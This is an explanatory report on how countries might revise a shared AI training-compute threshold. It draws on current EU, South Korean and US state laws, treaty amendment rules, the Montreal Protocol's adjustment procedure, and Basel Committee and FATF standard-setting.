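# International procedures for revising a shared AI compute threshold

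## What a compute threshold is and why an agreed number is hard to change

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty, review or ban applies to an AI model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while the model learns from data. Legislators in the European Union, South Korea and three US states have put such thresholds into law, and several proposed treaties would set one for states to share. A shared threshold is hard to keep up to date because training methods keep improving, and majority support among the parties is not enough to change a number fixed by treaty. Most of the procedures that might solve this problem come from older fields, including ozone protection, banking, and air and sea transport.

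### What the number counts

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in a format computers use for decimals. FLOP is a total, and newcomers often confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) would therefore occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week, and a run of 10^26 would occupy ten times as many. Newer chips are faster, but only developers with a great deal of money can carry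 out runs of this size.

Regulators care about what a model can do, and compute is a stand-in for that. The link rests on scaling laws, which researchers have observed in experiments. As compute, training data and model size grow together, a model's errors on new data fall fairly predictably. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped.

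Regulators use compute instead of measuring abilities directly mostly because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A developer can easily estimate training compute before the run starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without learning how the model works. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves universities and small firms alone. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend the threshold as an "initial filter". Crossing it should trigger a notification and a closer review, and the results of the review should determine which precautions the developer has to take. Used this way, the threshold can be somewhat wrong without doing much damage. If it is too low, it creates paperwork for harmless models, and if it is too high, some risky models go unexamined. The number would have to be much more accurate if crossing it triggered a ban.

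Laws also differ on which operations count. In AGORA's copy, *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on the most advanced models, counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes. The EU AI Act's preamble also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler (2024) wanted to count only the large initial run, partly because the later steps usually took about 1% as much compute. Developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning, so the choice now matters. Two governments could both set a threshold of 10^26 operations and still cover different models. A shared threshold would therefore need a shared counting rule, and when Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard method for measuring training compute.

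### Thresholds in force and proposed in December 2026

- The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, a measure that alters parts of a law within powers the law itself gives.
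- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the number to a presidential decree, which puts it at 10^26 FLOP. The government can issue a new decree without going back to the National Assembly.
- California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models above 10^26 operations. Only the legislature can change that, but the state's Department of Technology must advise it every year on whether to, starting by 1 January 2027.
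- New York's RAISE Act uses the same number and takes effect on 1 January 2027. By KPMG's account, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the job of updating definitions as technology and national and international standards develop.
- Illinois also chose 10^26. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's. In the engrossed bill, an earlier text than the signed Act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a state agency send legislators any recommended updates once a year, from 2029.

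In all three states, the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so compute is already used alongside a second test. More states may join, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

The US federal government, by contrast, has no compute threshold in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first one anywhere. It required developers to report models above 10^26 operations and let the Secretary of Commerce revise that number. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a later Trump order sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models and leaves the compute figure to the director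 of the National Security Agency. One official can quickly revise a threshold set under an executive order, but the next president can also remove it in a day.

The 10^26 threshold spread by imitation rather than international agreement. Illinois modelled its law on California's, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that New York and California use the same compute benchmark, including fine-tuning. None of these governments has to change its threshold when another does. California has partly addressed this on its own by requiring its Department of Technology to consider thresholds in international standards when it makes recommendations, and to align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. If countries agreed on a number, California would at least have to consider it.

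Treaty proposals mostly set lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and finds suggested thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, which differ by up to a factor of 10,000. They differ partly because they serve different purposes. Some proposals call for oversight above the threshold, others add a higher tier in which only an international laboratory may build models, and one forbids all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The review also reports broad agreement that any such threshold would need periodic revision.

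### Why a fixed number drifts

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves as researchers find better training methods, model designs and uses of data. According to one estimate, the gains for language models are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. As efficiency improves, developers can train a model as capable as those the legislators worried about while using less compute than the threshold.

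As budgets grow and computing gets cheaper, more models cross a fixed threshold. Crowell & Moring put the number of models above 10^26 at a handful today, and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be ordinary for their time, and an office that can study a handful of models closely cannot give 200 the same attention.

A single compute threshold can be too broad and too narrow at the same time. Critics made both complaints about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that also used 10^26 and that the governor vetoed in 2024. They said that unless the state could bring in other measures as the technology developed, the bill would catch routine work and miss smaller models with worrying abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

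Recalibration means resetting a number so that a rule keeps its intended effect. For compute thresholds, even the direction is in dispute, since better algorithms are a reason to lower the number and the many ordinary models above it are a reason to raise it. A relative threshold, defined against the largest training runs of the day, is one way to avoid repeated recalibration. SB 53 sets a fixed figure but partly follows this approach by requiring the Department of Technology to advise on keeping the figure aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

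When the parties to a treaty cannot agree to revise a compute threshold, the number stays the same but the set of models it covers keeps changing. A deadlock therefore changes the policy in a way nobody voted for, whereas in most agreements it leaves the existing bargain in place.

### The default rule for changing a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies rules for amending treaties that have none of their own. Article 39 allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, which covers treaties among many states, anyone proposing an amendment must notify all parties, and all have the right to take part in the negotiation, but the amendment binds only those that accept it. A party that does not accept it keeps its rights and duties under the old text, including in its dealings with parties that did. A state that joins later becomes a party to the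 amended treaty unless it says otherwise, but the old text governs its relations with parties that have not accepted the amendment.

Suppose twenty states agree to review every model above 10^26 FLOP. Five years later, training methods have improved and the states negotiate an amendment lowering the threshold to 10^25. Twelve accept it and eight do not. The twelve now owe each other reviews at 10^25, but the old threshold of 10^26 still applies between any of them and any of the eight. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a reason to carry it out in one of the eight. The twelve can foresee this, so each has a reason to wait before accepting. The law is designed to protect states from obligations they never took on, but this makes it poorly suited to a technical number that changes often.

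A state usually accepts an amendment by ratifying it, which means formally consenting to be bound after signing, normally with its parliament's approval. Ratification may never happen. The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1970 and has never ratified it, though the State Department considers many of its provisions binding as customary international law.

Before ratification, the parties have to adopt a text. Many treaty bodies do this by consensus, which means the text passes without a vote if nobody formally objects. UN climate conferences make their decisions this way. Consensus gives a reluctant state considerable leverage, and for compute that state might well be one that hosts the developers closest to the threshold.

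All this adds to the lead time, the period between when a new number is proposed or agreed and when it takes legal effect. Even a law passed by a single legislature takes time to come into force. California's took effect three months after the governor signed it, and New York's will have taken more than a year, going by the dates in KPMG's summary. A treaty amendment must first be negotiated and then approved by as many countries as its terms require.

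However, Article 40 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and treaty drafters have used that exception for decades. Some treaties allow adjustments, in which the parties change a number already in the treaty through a simplified procedure, and the change binds them without new ratification. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can use adjustments to speed up the phase-out of substances it already lists. Other treaties use tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. Parties to the 1974 convention on safety at sea update most of its technical rules this way, so governments that don't reply no longer hold up the rest. Both procedures depend on states having agreed to them when they joined the treaty.

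### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty contains a shared compute threshold. The closest equivalent is the EU's, which applies across 27 countries, but the EU set it through its own legislative process, and no group of independent states has a comparable one. Existing international initiatives, such as the OECD's 2019 AI principles and the G7's 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct, rest mostly on voluntary commitments or broad principles, as Scholefield and colleagues point out.

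CSIS observes that international meetings on AI have since turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, but it also sees signs of an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel would be useful in a crisis, but it comes with no common rule.

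In the newest proposal, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November 2026 for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which the UK would pursue through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: AI does what people want and they can step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public can trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the wrong hands. None of the four is a compute threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could in principle include a threshold. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises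 international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants this agreement before it brings in a dedicated AI law at home. The G20 works by consensus and does not legislate, so any number in the Compact would probably begin as a political promise, and its signatories would still have to decide how to change it.

### Four views of how to revise a shared number

One view is that the parties should vote on changes to the threshold, and that a large enough majority should bind every state, including those that voted against, as the Montreal Protocol provides for chemicals it already controls. Another is that experts should agree on a non-binding standard, which each state would then write into its own law. The Basel Committee on bank regulation and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) on money laundering work this way. A third is that states should negotiate a formula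 once and let it update the number automatically, along the lines of the limits on what airlines and shipowners must pay in compensation. The last is that a standing body should have the power to set the number, as several draft AI agreements propose and the EU AI Act already allows.

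## Deciding by a vote that binds every party: the Montreal Protocol

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can change a limit already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the new limit binds all of them, including any that voted against it. They have adopted new limits under this procedure at seven meetings since 1990 without sending the changes to national parliaments for ratification, and they seem never to have needed the vote.

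### The case for a binding vote

Ordinary amendments can split a treaty into several overlapping ones. Something similar to the previous section's invented twenty-state example happened to the Montreal Protocol, because its parties have amended it as well as adjusting it. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, counted 188 members in November 2004. The 1990 amendment was in force for 175 of them, the 1992 amendment for 164, the 1997 amendment for 121 and the 1999 amendment for only 84. The obligations between any two governments therefore depended on which amendments both had ratified. Amendments are also slow to take effect. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took about seven years to enter into force, and an amendment to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, adopted in 1995, still had no legal effect in August 2006.

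Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, argued that consensus decision-making had stifled new law and produced "least-common denominator results", and welcomed the adjustment procedure as a modest first step beyond consensus. Gehring argues that the principle of consent allows states to give an international body the power to decide, in answer to the objection that states should not have to obey rules they have not accepted. A state that joins the Protocol agrees in advance to a procedure for changing certain numbers, and it can read that procedure before it signs.

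The argument is especially strong for a compute threshold, because an adjustment would change it for everyone on the same day. Developers would gain nothing by moving their training runs, and no state would have a reason to wait for the others to act.

Legal opinion has moved some way towards this view. The Institut de Droit International (2023), an association of international lawyers, finds that the powers of conferences of the parties, the regular meetings of a treaty's members, are expanding and now include law-making. *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* describes these conferences as essentially "international legislatures". Gehring, however, found no other treaty system that had copied the Montreal procedure and suspects that it went too far. Other environmental treaties with fast procedures usually let a state opt out, and under the 1992 Baltic Sea convention a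 single objection blocks the change. The Montreal procedure is rare but not unique, since Gallagher mentions a few older rules that bind dissenting states, such as those for air navigation over the high seas.

AI treaty proposals have adopted the Montreal Protocol's regular meetings more readily than its binding vote. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, and a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review it. The articles on revising the threshold contain no voting rule, and a future international agency would eventually take over adjusting it. Until then, the parties would presumably rely on consensus or ordinary amendment. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses the ozone treaties as a model for an agreement that caps training compute.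 A new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, and the parties would have to agree to them. If unanimity looks too unlikely, Finke adds, the treaty could name a subset of signatories whose agreement would be enough. That comes close to a binding vote, but Finke doesn't specify which signatories would be in the subset.

### How the procedure works

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the procedure:

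1. Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs. Article 6 provides for these assessments, and under Article 2(9) the parties base their decisions on them.
2. The Protocol's Secretariat, its permanent office, sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties must make "every effort" to reach consensus.
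4. If that fails, they can vote as a last resort. An adjustment needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting. That majority must include more than half of the voting developing countries that qualify for extra time under the treaty, and more than half of the other voting parties.
5. The depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records (here the UN Secretary-General), notifies every party.
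6. The adjustment takes effect for all parties six months after the notice, unless the decision sets a different date.

Only parties present and voting count, so a minority of the membership could bind the rest. The most recent meeting to adopt an adjustment, in Quito in 2018, was attended by 144 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–9 November 2018*. If the adjustment had gone to a vote, 96 of them could have changed the limits for all 197 parties, provided they included the necessary majority of each group.

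An outvoted state has few ways to avoid being bound. It cannot exempt itself through a reservation, a declaration that it does not accept part of a treaty, because the Protocol allows none. It can take stricter measures than the parties have agreed, but not weaker ones. It can withdraw with a year's notice once it has been a party for four years, though Finke reports that no state ever has. A state that left would lose trade, because the parties must ban trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty.

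Finke suggests letting states leave an AI agreement with four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it, because a rival outside the agreement could build a large data centre in about that time. If the same agreement adopted the Montreal Protocol's six-month delay, an outvoted state that could invoke the clause could leave before the new threshold applied to it. The notice period would have to be longer than the delay for the vote to bind states that objected strongly enough to leave.

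### Who can block a change

Under the 1987 text, adjustments needed a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990), adopted at the parties' second meeting, replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among other parties.

Gallagher attributes the change to the parties' new concern for developing countries that used little of the chemicals. Developing countries had more than three-quarters of the world's people but accounted for less than 16% of consumption, so their combined consumption counted for very little under the old test, while a few heavy users could block any adjustment. Developing countries could still have blocked one by their numbers if enough of them had joined, but many had not. The phase-out would have failed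 if developing countries had taken up CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, as rich countries gave them up. The same meeting therefore set up a fund to pay their extra costs and gave them half the say over it. States had to ratify the new voting rule because it changed the treaty's procedure and not just one of its numbers.

A compute treaty would face a similar choice, but with power distributed more awkwardly among its parties. A test based on each state's share of the world's training compute would favour the countries with the largest developers, much as the consumption test favoured the largest users of CFCs. A simple headcount would have the opposite problem. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the 32 members of NATO. With 33 parties, 22 votes would be enough, so the NATO states could set the threshold without China, which would probably have little reason to sign.

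Separate majorities would not help much either. If one group consisted of the states that host leading developers, and only the United States and China qualified, each would have a veto, because a majority of two is two. The ozone rule works because each group contains dozens of states, so no single one can block a decision. A larger group of host states, perhaps including Britain, France and Canada, could again outvote China. Any rule acceptable to both leading powers would probably give each a veto, and the vote would then be useful mainly for stopping smaller states from holding up the rest.

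### What still needs ratification

The parties can use Article 2(9) only for chemicals the treaty already controls. To add a new chemical, they must amend the treaty under Article 2(10), following the ozone treaties' ordinary procedure, and the amendment binds only states that ratify it.

At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties adopted an adjustment and an amendment on the same day. The adjustment took effect a little over eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The *Amendment To The Montreal Protocol On Substances That Deplete The Ozone Layer* (1990) did not take effect until 10 August 1992, more than two years after the meeting. The parties had tried to speed it up by requiring only 20 ratifications instead of the 38 that the normal rule would have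 required. CORDIS's *Montreal Protocol amendment increases CFC/halon controls* notes that, for the European Community, only the amendment needed approval.

The most recent example is the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which brought hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) under the protocol. These refrigerants do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. According to the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), the parties adopted it under the amendment procedure, and it entered into force only in January 2019.

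In practice, the parties use amendment and adjustment in sequence. In 1992 they amended the Protocol to cover methyl bromide, a fumigant used in farming, and HCFCs, less harmful chemicals that replaced CFCs for a time. Starting in 1995, they tightened the limits on both by adjustment. For compute, changing 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 would be an adjustment. Adding a threshold based on something else, such as the results of a dangerous-capability test, would be closer to adding a chemical. If a treaty allowed adjustments only to the compute figure, parties that concluded compute was no longer enough would have to ratify an amendment to add another measure. The drafters could avoid this by including a second measure from the start, even with a very lenient limit.

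### Seven rounds of adjustments

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings. The dates in the table apply to developed countries unless it says otherwise.

| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Faster cuts in CFCs and in halons, chemicals used in fire-fighting; CFCs to end by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs to end by 1996 and halons by 1994 |
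| Vienna, 1995 | Lower cap on HCFCs; methyl bromide to end by 2010; later deadlines for developing countries |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide to end by 2005 |
| Beijing, 1999 | Step-by-step end to the extra production allowed for developing countries' needs |
| Montreal, 2007 | Faster end to HCFCs |
| Quito, 2018 | A few small uses of HCFCs allowed to continue |

The parties used this procedure to turn a 50% cut in CFC consumption into a ban, and no country had to ratify the changes. The original 1987 schedule, reproduced by PacLII, a legal database for the Pacific islands, required countries to halve their consumption from 1986 levels by the year starting in July 1998. In 1990 the parties replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date forward to 1 January 1996, with a 75% cut two years earlier. Some exceptions remained for uses the parties agreed were essential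 and for production to meet developing countries' needs.

The difference mattered for the ozone layer. Gallagher cites projections for chlorine in the atmosphere, which then stood at about 3.6 parts per billion. Even with the 1987 treaty in force, it would have risen to 6.1 by the middle of this century. Under the 1990 changes, which included the amendment as well as the adjustment, it would peak at about 4.0 before 2000.

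In the 1995 round, the parties adopted the changes in Vienna on 7 December. According to the official notice, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), the UN Secretary-General notified governments on 5 February 1996, and the changes to Annexes A, B and C, which cover CFCs, halons, HCFCs and some other substances, took effect on 5 August. The parties chose a later date, 1 January 1997, for methyl bromide in Annex E. The six-month waiting period starts with the notice, so the two months it took to send the notice added to the delay.

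Other rounds took about as long, with seven to ten months between decision and legal effect. The Copenhagen adjustments of November 1992 took effect on 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Those of September 1997 took effect on 4 June 1998, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1997 in Montreal at the Ninth Meeting*. The Quito changes of November 2018 took effect on 21 June 2019.

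Gehring wrote in 2007 that the parties had taken all adjustment decisions up to then by consensus, which covers the first five rounds. There is no sign of a vote in the last two. For the Quito round, neither UNEP's *Decision XXX/2* nor the depositary's notice, the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), mentions one.

No state has yet had to obey an ozone limit it voted against. The possibility of a vote may have made consensus easier, since a state that expects to lose gains little by holding out and may prefer to bargain for an exception. Or governments may have proposed only adjustments that everyone could accept, in which case the voting rule made little difference. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the record isn't enough to separate their effects. Nobody knows whether a powerful state would obey such a limit after voting against it, and US court rulings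 on the parties' decisions add to the doubt.

### Changing how things count

The parties can also change how the treaty measures a chemical. Each controlled chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, which is how much ozone a kilogram of it destroys compared with a kilogram of a standard CFC. Governments multiply tonnes by this number to work out how much of their limit they have used. In 1995 the parties lowered the figure for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6, so 1,000 tonnes counted as 600 instead of 700. They have since gained the power to adjust global warming potentials, which are used in the same way to measure the climate effects of HFCs.

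A compute treaty would need the same power, because governments already disagree about which operations to count. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for a model's initial training run and another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, above a threshold of 10^26. If only the initial run counts, the model is well below the threshold. A change to the counting rule could therefore cover or exempt many models without changing the threshold, so it should require the same procedure and majorities as a change to the threshold.

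Changing how compute is counted would have a bigger effect than changing the conversion factor did for methyl bromide. Each country's methyl bromide limit was a percentage of its own 1991 level, calculated with the same factor, so lowering the factor should have reduced both the limit and the measured consumption. A fixed compute threshold has no such baseline. If the parties counted more kinds of compute, they would in effect lower the threshold unless they also raised the number.

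### How much of this carries over to AI

Gehring thinks governments accepted binding adjustments because the political risk was small. The chemicals were well known, and negotiators already expected to phase them out. Adjustments mostly changed the timing. The exceptions were minor, such as the parties' 2018 decision to let HCFC use continue for servicing existing fire-protection equipment, for solvents in making rocket engines and for aerosols to treat burns (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*).

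Governments have no such shared expectation about compute. Miotti's draft assumes that the threshold must fall as algorithms improve, while Finke's paper is about when to raise it. A state that accepted a binding vote on compute could not tell whether it was agreeing to tighter or looser rules. Drafters could reduce this risk by limiting how far a single decision may move the threshold, for example to a factor of ten, and requiring ratification for larger changes.

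Substitutes also made the ozone decisions easier. According to Gehring, the technology panel brought together companies that used the chemicals and companies that made alternatives. Once the panel had found that a substitute existed, a government could no longer defend a weak limit by claiming there wasn't one. Whether AI developers need a substitute depends on what happens above the threshold. If they only have to notify a regulator and go through a review, they can still train the model. If training above it is illegal, as in Miotti's draft, their main alternative is to get more out of less compute, which makes the threshold go out of date.

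Measurement is less of an obstacle for AI, because only a few companies would have anything to report. Parties to the Montreal Protocol report their production, imports and exports of controlled substances to a common Secretariat every year. States could report large training runs in the same way, but they would first need a common method for counting them.

The procedure would be slow for AI but probably not useless. Finke contrasts ozone depletion, which was slow and roughly linear, with AI development, which is fast and exponential. A proposal has to circulate for six months, and the new limit takes about eight more to apply, for a minimum of around 14 months. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, developers would by then need about a third as much compute for the same performance. If the parties meet once a year and a proposal just misses the deadline, the wait is 26 months,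 and developers would need about a seventh as much. That is a large change, but the thresholds in existing proposals differ by factors of ten or more. Article 2(9) already allows the parties to set a different starting date, and an AI version could shorten both the circulation period and the wait before a new limit applies.

The expert panels would be the hardest part to reproduce. They don't set the limits, but Gehring argues that they have influence because they keep questions of fact separate from the bargaining, so a government that rejects a limit has to admit that it is protecting its own interests. This works only if governments trust the panel. In a small example from Quito, the technology panel reported that some HCFC uses were still necessary, and the parties wrote those uses into the treaty and asked the panel to report again in 2023 and 2027 on stocks and alternatives.

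AI has expert reviews, such as the International AI Safety Report that Scholefield and colleagues draw on, but no treaty meeting has to act on the reviews' findings. AI experts also agree less than ozone experts did. Finke thinks that a survey of American and Chinese specialists on the main risks and how to address them would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, though views may converge as the risks become clearer. Governments could weigh the risks differently from any panel, for example by caring more about unemployment than about AI systems escaping human control. A two-thirds majority could still outvote such a government, but it could not show that the government was wrong on the facts. In the ozone case, being able to show this probably made voting unnecessary.

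## Expert committees agree a standard and each state enacts it: Basel and FATF

Experts in bank regulation and anti-money-laundering agree on a number and publish it as a standard with no legal force. Each government then writes it into its own law, a step known as national enactment. Unlike parties to the Montreal Protocol, these governments do not agree in advance to obey limits they might vote against.

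The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank regulators that sets minimum standards for the capital banks must hold against losses. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that publishes recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. Basel is good at measuring the effects of a number before changing it, but has trouble getting countries to apply the revised standard on time. FATF puts more pressure on governments to comply, but it rarely changes its numerical thresholds.

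### The case for a standard without legal force

Nobody has to ratify a Basel or FATF standard, so a committee can change a number at an ordinary meeting. Agreeing is also less risky for a government, because it can decline to enact a standard it dislikes. The United States and China would therefore not need to insist on a veto. The EU and South Korea could enact a change quickly, because neither needs a vote in parliament to change the threshold.

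The people who write these standards also have to apply them. The working group behind the Basel Committee's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006) came from the central banks and regulators of 14 countries, along with European officials. They collected confidential figures from banks in their own countries, which a conference of diplomats could hardly have done. Bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute are the beginnings of such a group for AI.

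A state can agree to a standard and then do nothing, so both bodies use peer review, in which experts from other countries examine a member's rules and publish what they find. Governments dislike bad reviews, but they don't always act on them. In 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of its four grades, and the EU faced no penalty.

### How a bank capital ratio works

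A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators want more capital behind risky assets than behind safe ones, so they multiply each asset by a risk weight and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets. The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, and the Basel minimum is 8%.

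Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to home buyers and $100 million to companies. The first Basel standard, from 1988, gave mortgages a weight of 50% and company loans a weight of 100%. Under that standard, the bank has risk-weighted assets of $150 million and needs capital of 8% of that, or $12 million.

Basel II, which the Committee agreed in 2004, let large banks calculate the weights from their own loss records. Suppose our bank's records support 40% for the mortgages and 90% for the company loans. Its risk-weighted assets fall to $130 million and its required capital to $10.4 million, although its loans have not changed.

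The Basel Committee wanted to reward banks for measuring risk better without reducing capital across the whole system. Its stated aim in *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006) was broadly to maintain the total. It therefore multiplied the credit-risk part of these banks' risk-weighted assets by a scaling factor of 1.06. This raises our bank's risk-weighted assets from $130 million to $137.8 million and its required capital to about $11 million, which is still 8% below the original $12 million. A factor of about 1.15 would restore the full amount.

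With the scaling factor, the Committee could raise or lower the total by changing one number, without rewriting the hundreds of pages of rules behind it.

### What the impact studies found

Regulators tested Basel II on real banks before it took effect. In a quantitative impact study, banks calculate their required capital under the old and new rules and send both figures to their regulators.

The US version began in October 2004 with 26 institutions. According to the Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), their total required capital would have fallen by 15.5%, and the median institution's by 26%. Required capital would have fallen by 74% for home equity credit lines and 61% for other mortgages, but risen by 66% for credit cards.

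US regulators spent months trying to explain these results. The economy was doing well, which made loans look safer than they would in a recession. Banks had also used different data and methods, partly because the rules gave them a choice, and nobody had checked their submissions. The regulators still could not tell whether the study overstated or understated the capital that banks would eventually need.

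The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, nevertheless concluded that the framework would produce "unacceptable capitalization outcomes", and also thought it was too early to commit to specific changes. In September 2005 the US agencies decided to go ahead, but to give banks more time to prepare and set stricter floors on how far capital could fall. *Basel Committee postpones release of QIS5 data to June*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, attributes a year's delay in US implementation to the 15.5% result.

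The fifth study covered 31 countries and more than 350 banks. The Basel Committee also used some of the American data. For large international banks in the main member countries, required capital fell by 6.8% on average, with the 1.06 factor already included. The effect on smaller banks depended heavily on where they were:

| Group of banks | Change in required capital |
|---|---|
| Large banks, main member countries | −6.8% |
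| Smaller banks, main member countries | −11.3% |
| Smaller banks, European countries | −15.4% |
| Smaller banks, other countries | +19.5% |

On 24 May 2006 the Basel Committee decided to keep the factor at 1.06. It explained that good economic conditions had affected the results by an amount it could not calculate, and that the data were still uncertain (Basel Committee, 2006). It relied on national supervisors to make sure banks stayed well capitalised in good times and bad.

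The Committee chose not to recalibrate. If the aim was to keep total capital unchanged, a 6.8% fall implied a factor of at least 1.14, by a rough calculation (1.06 divided by 0.932). The Committee's reason for waiting was sensible, since a number based on bad data could have been wrong in either direction. But waiting also favoured banks, because the lower requirement applied while the data remained uncertain. The Committee published the full results on 16 June, more than three weeks after the decision, so outsiders could not challenge its reading of them beforehand.

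The global financial crisis began in 2007 in American mortgages, the type of lending for which the US study had shown some of the largest cuts. The crisis supports the regulators' warning about data from good years. It doesn't show that 1.06 was the wrong number, because Basel II was not yet in force in the United States and had barely started elsewhere.

### The output floor and its three timetables

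The Committee dropped the scaling factor in December 2017, in its last round of post-crisis reforms, and strengthened a different safeguard called the output floor. Each bank must now calculate its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with standard weights. The figure it uses cannot be lower than 72.5% of the standard figure. Suppose our bank's standard figure is still $150 million, but its models now give $90 million. The floor is $108.75 million, so the bank needs $8.7 million of capital instead of $7.2 million.

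If banks' models become more optimistic, their results fall, even after being multiplied by the scaling factor of 1.06. The floor deals with this weakness by using weights that the bank doesn't choose. A compute threshold has a similar weakness if each developer decides which operations to count.

The floor now stands in the Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*. Originally it was supposed to start phasing in during 2022, but the Committee postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. Governments then went their own ways:

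| Jurisdiction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Most of the package has applied since January 2025. The floor rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030. The part on trading risks is delayed. |
| United Kingdom | Most of the package starts on 1 January 2027. |
| United States | Regulators have not yet adopted final rules. |

The American delay began with a 2023 proposal that banks fought hard. Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026) describes "nearly three years of controversy" before the agencies issued a replacement in March 2026. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), the new version raises the bank size at which the full rules apply from $100 billion to $700 billion.

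The effect on capital changed too. Regulators expect requirements to fall modestly for the banks affected (Debevoise, 2026), and Roundtable Weekly's *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2026) puts the fall at 2.4% for the largest banks. The United States will therefore slightly cut capital requirements as it adopts a standard that the Committee wrote to strengthen banks.

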